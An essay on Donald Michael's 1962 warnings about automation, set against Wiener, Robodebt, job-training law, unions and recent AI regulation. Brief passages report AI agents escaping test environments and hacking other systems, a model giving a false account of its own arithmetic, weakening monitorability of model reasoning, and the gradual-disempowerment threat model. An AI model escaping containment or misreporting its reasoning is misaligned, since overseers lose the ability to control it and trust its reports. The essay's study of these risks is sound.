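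The public is in much the position Michael described. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers. According to *Feds*, a news report for The Record (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA also told them in its guidance to find and remove several older methods, without saying that anyone had broken or weakened those methods, so operators have to make expensive changes on trust.

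Most specialists are in the same position. Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that he was "fairly surprised" to see such a warning. Michael divided people into those who understand computers and those who don't. Persichetti understands the subject, but he was still an outsider because he did not work in the right place.

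There is a good case for secrecy here, since publishing the methods would help attackers before defenders had finished replacing the affected systems. Anthropic has also been open when it thought the risk was low. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in some detail an attack on a new signature scheme called HAWK and another on a reduced version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. In November, the company showed its results on another family of methods to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing them. Within five months, it had published one set of findings, published another after consultation, and withheld a third. All three decisions may have been right, but each time the company was deciding what everyone else would know.

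### Wiener's warning

Michael relied on Norbert Wiener for the idea that even experts might not understand their machines. He quoted two passages from Wiener's 1960 *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener was discussing the checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM, which Michael also used as evidence of machine thinking. A simple program of this kind gives numerical weights to factors such as lost pieces and freedom of movement, and picks the move with the best total. A learning program also reviews past games and changes the weights to those that fit best with winning. Its tactics may then surprise even its programmer. Wiener concluded that such methods leave the people who design and run a machine without "an effective understanding" of much of how it reaches its results.

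Wiener was concerned with control. People steer by acting, watching what happens and correcting themselves, so they need to know when to turn a machine off as well as have a switch to do it. He compared people without that knowledge to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot feel what position they are in. The speed of the machines makes the problem worse. If someone programs a factory to make as many bottles as possible, the unsold stock may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

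Wiener allowed that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they make "sooner or later", but argued that later might be too late. Michael left out that concession and, inside the quotation, replaced Wiener's "automatization" with his own word, "[cybernation]". Wiener was writing about machines that learn, whereas cybernation includes automatic lathes and payroll computers, which do not.

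Michael also did not mention that Samuel had replied in *Science* in September 1960. Samuel insisted that a computer has no will of its own and that only what people put into it comes out. This was reasonable for his own program, which used few enough weights that he could print and read them. But the argument does not extend to larger machines. A modern neural network also only calculates from its inputs, and that does not make the calculation easier to follow.

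In politics, Michael argued, most people would be unable to judge one computer program against another even if the government opened its raw data and programs to everyone and the opposition had its own computers. His example was military planning, where analysts fed assumptions about weapons and enemy behavior into computerized war games. Secrecy, he wrote, only kept the layman from finding out "what he probably would not be able to understand anyway".

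Michael did not distinguish dependence on experts from the problem Wiener raised. People depended on experts long before computers, and a citizen who can't follow a budget forecast can ask an economist who can, but the citizen in Wiener's case has nobody to ask because even the designer doesn't understand the result.

### A rule anyone could follow

Neither argument explains one of the worst failures of automated government. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency reclaimed benefits using a method that became known as Robodebt. The agency took a person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it by 26, and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight. If that was more than the person had reported, the agency claimed a debt, and the person had to prove it wrong.

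A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then be out of work for the second half and correctly report no income while on benefits. The calculation spread the earnings evenly over the whole year, so it showed income of A$1,000 in every fortnight and produced a debt. The agency had used tax records before, but its staff had checked them by hand. Without that check, it went from about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

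The Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021 and found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. She called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that the social services department had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging income in this way was not lawful, and that officials later misled the investigating ombudsman.

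For most of the scheme's life, people knew what the computer was doing but could not make the government stop. Anyone could understand the rule, and newspapers were explaining it by January 2017. The legal advice was secret, however, and that secrecy mattered. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that such debts had no legal basis. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government neither appealed nor changed its practice. It gave way only in November 2019, when a case was before the Federal Court.

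Michael's warning about indifference fits Robodebt better than anything he wrote about ignorance. He feared that planners who worked with computers would come to treat individuals with the "relative indifference" of managers in large self-service stores, who find a single complaint too much trouble. He was thinking of officials who would assign jobs to displaced workers, but the officials who ran Robodebt showed the same attitude.

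### Systems their builders cannot fully trace

Neural networks are the kind of machine Wiener was worried about. Nobody writes the rules that a large language model follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the output is good, and engineers can look up every number but can only partly explain what the numbers do together. Reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works can partly substitute for that understanding, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

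Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how one of Anthropic's models produced particular answers. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it gave the plausible but wrong explanation that it had carried the one, as schoolchildren learn to do.

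The method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take a person a few hours to analyze. This is good evidence for Wiener's view that people can eventually understand such machines. It also supports his worry about time, because the model had answered in seconds.

Sometimes people can check a result without understanding how the machine found it. The cryptographer Matthew Green makes this point about Anthropic's July attacks in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). The attack on HAWK recovers the secret keys of a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours, so anyone can run the code to check it. The AES result is only a subtle speedup and is harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but human experts often still have to make sure that the theorem states what was intended. Michael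 overlooked the possibility of checking results this way, though it doesn't help much with the decisions he cared about, such as the size of a defense budget, which nobody can prove right by running code.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in a case where a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the company that did the scoring had to explain clearly how it had used the customer's data, and that a complex formula was not enough. If the company believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show them to a court or regulator, which would weigh the customer's right to information against the company's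 interest in secrecy. The judges in effect agreed with Michael that publishing a program does not make people understand it.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an official or a company relies on an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk to make a decision that significantly affects someone. The right was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, so few people are likely to benefit before then.

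Even in full force, these rights have limits. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. That helps someone contest a refusal, but it doesn't explain how a neural network works. And the rights belong to individuals with a decision to contest, whereas Michael was mostly thinking of policies that apply to everyone.

Michael thought citizens would lack someone independent who could judge the machine on their behalf, and outside audit comes closest to filling that role. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models before their release and can find dangerous behavior without fully explaining its causes. But in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the institute acknowledged that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier systems. It works in partnership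 with developers and does not seek to impose requirements on them, so what it can see depends partly on the companies it examines.

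## Why Michael expected government to act too late

Michael wrote that federal agencies had never been known for using their powers vigorously, and he saw no reason to expect better of a new agency for cybernation. He also doubted that Congress would create one in time. In his account, each delay makes the next one worse.

Michael expected the harm from automation to be scattered at first. Much of it would be jobs that were never offered, and even the firms causing it would not see it as a national problem. Foreign trade and other economic changes could hide the harm or add to it. An official who wanted to restrain a firm would have to show that its machines had removed more work than its extra output created, which Michael thought would become clear "only well after the fact". By then, a firm that wanted to go back would have to pay to remove the equipment and rebuild its old way of working,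 without knowing whether its competitors would do the same. Michael also did not see how government could enforce or pay for a general reversal.

Michael expected politics to add to the delay. Congress consisted largely of older men who had risen by seniority and voted money for short periods, but schools had to prepare children for jobs up to twenty years away. He doubted that Congress could recognize the problem "soon enough and then legislate well enough". Unions might have pushed it to act, but automation was shrinking the blue-collar workforce, and he feared that the unions would be too weak to recover before the crisis was obvious. He thought politicians would not approve an agency powerful enough to prevent the crisis until the crisis forced them to.

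Michael did think that a government relying on computers might learn to plan further ahead, because statistical models need years for their variables to average out. But members of Congress would then vote on programs that outlasted their terms, and some of their responsibility would pass to the computers that produced the plans.

### Stopping the machines, or agreeing to slow them

Michael argued that government could not make it illegal or unprofitable to develop cybernation. Many sciences already depended on computers, and better computers required research in almost every science, so a ban would stop nearly all new technology. Competition between nations also ruled out a ban, because a country needed new products and cheaper ways of making them to keep competing.

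This is a good argument against a general ban, but Michael did not consider a narrow one. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody had been hurt, and researchers generally complied. They agreed on conditions for resuming most of the work at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year. The pause was easier to keep than one on computers would have been, because few laboratories could do the experiments, most relied on public grants, and no company was yet selling the results.

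Firms could in theory agree to automate more slowly. Michael thought competitors were unlikely to see their common interest, and that if they did, the agreement would break antitrust law. The legal risk is real, and the law exists for good reason, since an agreement to hold back a technology can deprive the public of something useful as well as protect it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case.

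However, antitrust law permits more cooperation than Michael acknowledged. It generally exempts bargaining between unions and employers, even when the employers bargain as a group. Michael described such a bargain without noticing that it weakened his argument. The West Coast longshoremen's union had let shippers mechanize freely in exchange for a guarantee of existing jobs, early retirement and death benefits. Competitors can also cooperate on security, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in their joint statement on cryptography, but an agreement not to build a model would go much further.

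### *The Unprepared Society* and Collingridge's dilemma

In 1962 Michael warned that without answers the country could only "bumble along, very probably heading into disaster". He used similar words in *The Unprepared Society* (1968). Browning (1969), in *This is the way the world ends*, a review for the University of Michigan's student newspaper, quotes him as writing that it was no longer safe for society "to bumble through". By then he wanted long-range planning but doubted that anyone knew how to do it well. According to Kirkus Reviews (1968), he argued that hopes for planning assumed wisdom and good will that government departments did not train their staff to have, and that technocrats had their own interests to protect. He also cited psychological research showing that people ignore very threatening information unless they are offered a way to reduce the threat. In 1962 he had mostly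 expected people to recognize the harm too late, but his later argument implied that they might recognize it and still ignore it.

Michael added a cultural explanation in a 1970 address, published as *Technology and the Management of Change* (1973). He argued that Americans believed private enterprise produced the technology that brought progress, so they had little reason to let government choose among technologies and felt "deep cultural resistances" to the idea. He thought the chances of changing this were slim. He also admitted that nobody had the data to test such claims, including his own.

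The political scientist Yehezkel Dror (1969), in *Review of The Unprepared Society*, objected that Michael had ignored methods for dealing with an uncertain future, such as making decisions in stages and preparing for several outcomes. A government that uses these methods can act without correctly foreseeing the next twenty years, as long as it avoids commitments it cannot undo.

The British scholar David Collingridge built a theory on a similar idea in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His starting point, now called the Collingridge dilemma, is that people can easily change a technology while it is new but don't yet know what harm it will do. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know the harm, the technology has become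 part of the economy and is hard to change.

Michael had described much the same trap eighteen years earlier, including the installed equipment and the cost of going back. But the two men disagreed about how much could be foreseen. Michael thought he could see roughly what was coming and wanted government to plan for it, although he conceded in the same report that nobody could determine the consequences of cybernation "even in the medium long run". Collingridge took that ignorance as given. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists the remedies he preferred, including keeping several technical options open, building many small units instead of a few large ones, and making experts less dogmatic. The aim was to make mistakes easy to correct. Given how wrong Michael was about what computers could do by 1982, this was better advice than his. A school system that trusted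 his forecast would have spent the 1960s preparing children for conditions that arrived forty years later than he predicted, if they arrived at all.

Collingridge offers less help with Michael's other problem, competition. A firm may know exactly how to reverse a decision and still lose money by doing so alone. Firms do sometimes reverse automation that is losing them money. In 2024 the American discount chain Dollar General converted some or all of the self-checkout tills in about 12,000 stores to staffed ones, largely because of theft. It would have had no such financial reason if the machines had only eliminated other people's jobs, which was the kind of case that worried Michael.

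### The training act of 1962

Congress passed a law on automation within weeks of Michael's report, but the report cannot have prompted it, because the Senate had passed a version in August 1961. President Kennedy signed the law on March 15, 1962. In his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Manpower Development and Training Act* (1962), he called it perhaps the most significant employment legislation since 1946.

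*MDTA*, Kremen's history of the act, traces the concern to congressional hearings on automation in 1955 and 1960. At one of them Walter Buckingham, who directed a school of industrial management, said that the displaced worker "is not fired. He is the one who is not hired." Michael cited both sets of hearings, so he may have found the idea there before he saw it in *Time*. Members of Congress had heard about this hidden harm before he warned that they would overlook it.

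In the *Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962*, Congress declared that government leadership was necessary to keep the benefits of automation from becoming "burdens of widespread unemployment". It ordered the Secretary of Labor to find ways of "detecting in advance" how new technology might affect workers. The government would also pay for training and give unemployed trainees an allowance, at about the level of unemployment benefit, for up to a year.

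This is strong evidence against Michael's claim that Congress could not recognize the problem in time. It is weaker evidence against his doubt that Congress would legislate well. To get a full allowance, a trainee needed three years' work experience and a household to support. Young people aged 19 to 21 could each receive at most $20 a week, and together no more than 5 percent of the money. The act therefore mainly helped people who had lost jobs and did little for those who had never been hired. Michael had also asked who would pay for displaced workers to move to where there was work, and Congress dropped a plan to cover those costs.

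Much of the delay in passing the bill came from a dispute Michael had not foreseen, over whether the Labor Department or the state vocational schools would control the training. The schools' lobby submitted 34 amendments to the Senate, which accepted 20.

Close to two million people had enrolled by the early 1970s. Men mostly trained as machine-shop workers, mechanics and welders, and women for clerical work (Mullin 2022, *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training*). Some of these were routine jobs that Michael expected machines to take, but most were still available to the trainees. The economist Orley Ashenfelter later estimated that classroom training begun in 1964 raised men's earnings by $150 to $500 a year at first, but that perhaps half the gain was gone after five years. He estimated that women gained $300 to $600 a year, with no sign of fading.

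As unemployment fell below 4 percent, the program shifted from displaced workers to people who had never been ready for a steady job, and Congress replaced it in 1973. So the country had a response to mass displacement before any occurred, and repurposed it when none did. That was sensible, but it left little in place for later. Mullin reports that federal spending on employment and training has fallen from over 0.4 percent of GDP in the mid-to-late 1970s to around 0.1 percent. He also cites a 2016 survey in which Burt Barnow and Jeffrey Smith found that a later federal program had been, in Mullin's words, "worse than useless" for dislocated workers.

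Another law of 1962 fits Michael's account better. A Senate bill to regulate medicines more tightly had been losing its strongest provisions until July, when American newspapers reported that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad. In October Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to demand proof that new drugs worked. Congress needed a scandal before it would let an agency keep companies' products off the market, whereas training the unemployed needed only money and an agreement about who would spend it.

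### Weaker unions and unreported layoffs

Michael was right that the unions would lose strength. About 30 percent of American nonfarm workers belonged to one in 1962, about 20 percent in 1983 and about 10 percent in 2025, although the government's older and newer counts are not strictly comparable. But the number of union members and the number of factory jobs both kept growing until the late 1970s, so automation had not shrunk the unions as early as he expected. Employers' resistance, imports and the growth of jobs in services and in the less unionized South explain much of the later decline. Government workers, by contrast, joined unions in large numbers after Kennedy gave federal employees bargaining rights in January 1962, the month of Michael's report.

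A union can still act early where its members are hard to replace. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days and won rules on AI, including one that bars studios from making them use it. Most of the young workers whose hiring prospects have worsened in occupations exposed to AI have no union, and a union can't easily represent someone no firm has hired.

Michael's point about how hard it is to identify the cause of job losses has held up best. The payroll studies of young workers took years of data and still don't rule out other explanations, and employers' own accounts don't settle the matter. In March 2025 New York State began asking firms that gave notice of mass layoffs whether technological innovation or automation was a reason. Early in 2026 Bloomberg reported that about 160 companies had filed notices and none had answered yes. Yet Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that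 tracks layoffs, counted nearly 55,000 job cuts that American employers attributed to AI in 2025, under 5 percent of all the cuts they announced. Companies may prefer to tell investors that they are using AI than that their sales are weak, and may prefer not to give a state labor department any explanation.

In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed making large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter. Their bill would also count positions that employers decided not to fill because of AI, a number Michael thought would stay hidden. Even an honest employer would struggle to supply it, since managers rarely leave a post empty for a single reason, but a rough count would be better than none. The bill would count these effects only after they occurred, although Congress had told the Labor Department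 in 1962 to detect such effects in advance.

### AI laws before a catastrophe

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the risks of powerful technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if they would not. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who founded a competing AI company the same year. No leading laboratory paused. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The leading companies went on to build much more capable models.

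Michael's argument from competition explains well why no pause followed the 2023 letter, since each company and country could say that a rival would continue. His argument from science is weaker here. The letter asked for a pause only on the largest new models, so researchers could have kept using the computers and AI systems they already had. They would still have given up something, because later models solved problems that earlier ones could not.

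Legislators passed rules without waiting for a disaster, although the campaigns did not produce a moratorium. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to a November 2026 article by The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, and the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July that it was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

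Michael said that nobody would approve an agency with "very wide-ranging powers" in time, and none of the three states that passed these laws has created one that must approve a frontier model before its release. The laws do refute a broader reading of Michael, that legislators do nothing until the crisis has come. Stronger proposals failed in California and New York. Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was removed in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

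The main disputes in Washington have been over how far to cut back AI rules. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year limit on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York had still opened registration for developers by November 2026.

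The federal government has been much more willing to restrict AI when China is involved. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, as Morrison Foerster explained that month. Michael gave competition between countries as a reason why government could not hold the technology back, but in this case it has led the American government to hold back China's AI.

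The European Union's AI law is the best evidence against Michael's expectation that government would act too late. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law came before the incidents that now test it. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

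It is still unclear whether the Commission can use its power well. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such testing beyond the law's reach. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add most of the rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Commission could not enforce those rules until more than five years after the proposal. Michael was wrong that no such authority could exist before a crisis, at least outside the United States, but its slow start is much what he would have expected.

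The new American laws also cover a different kind of harm from the one he thought government would miss. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That definition would not cover the loss of a hundred thousand jobs because employers never advertised them. Legislators have found it easier to prepare for a possible sudden disaster than for gradual losses, which may already have begun.

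### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could gradually lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over those roles, a firm or state that keeps people in charge becomes slower and more expensive than its rivals. People then have less income and political influence, and so less power to change the rules. The process could become irreversible even if no single decision looked disastrous.

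Michael's argument closely resembles that of Kulveit and colleagues, though there is no evidence that they drew on him. In both, competition pushes everyone toward machines and weakens the people who might resist. Michael made this point about unions, while Kulveit and colleagues make it about citizens in general. He came nearest to their conclusion in the last sentence of his report, where he described a world "run by (and for?) ever more intelligent, ever more versatile slaves". For most of the report, though, he expected a human elite to govern with the machines' help. Kulveit and colleagues think that elites could lose control too, because they face the same pressure to hand over decisions.

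Michael described Congress as slow and old-fashioned, and a better one might have acted in time. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even a quick, well-informed government may fail, because it comes to depend less on the people it ought to protect. So far there is little evidence that governments are becoming less dependent on their people. They still raise much of their money by taxing wages, and total employment has held up. AI may also help people notice what they are losing and organize against it, much as Michael hoped computers would help government learn to plan. But knowing about the problem would not be enough to make a firm or country act if it expected to fall behind by acting alone.
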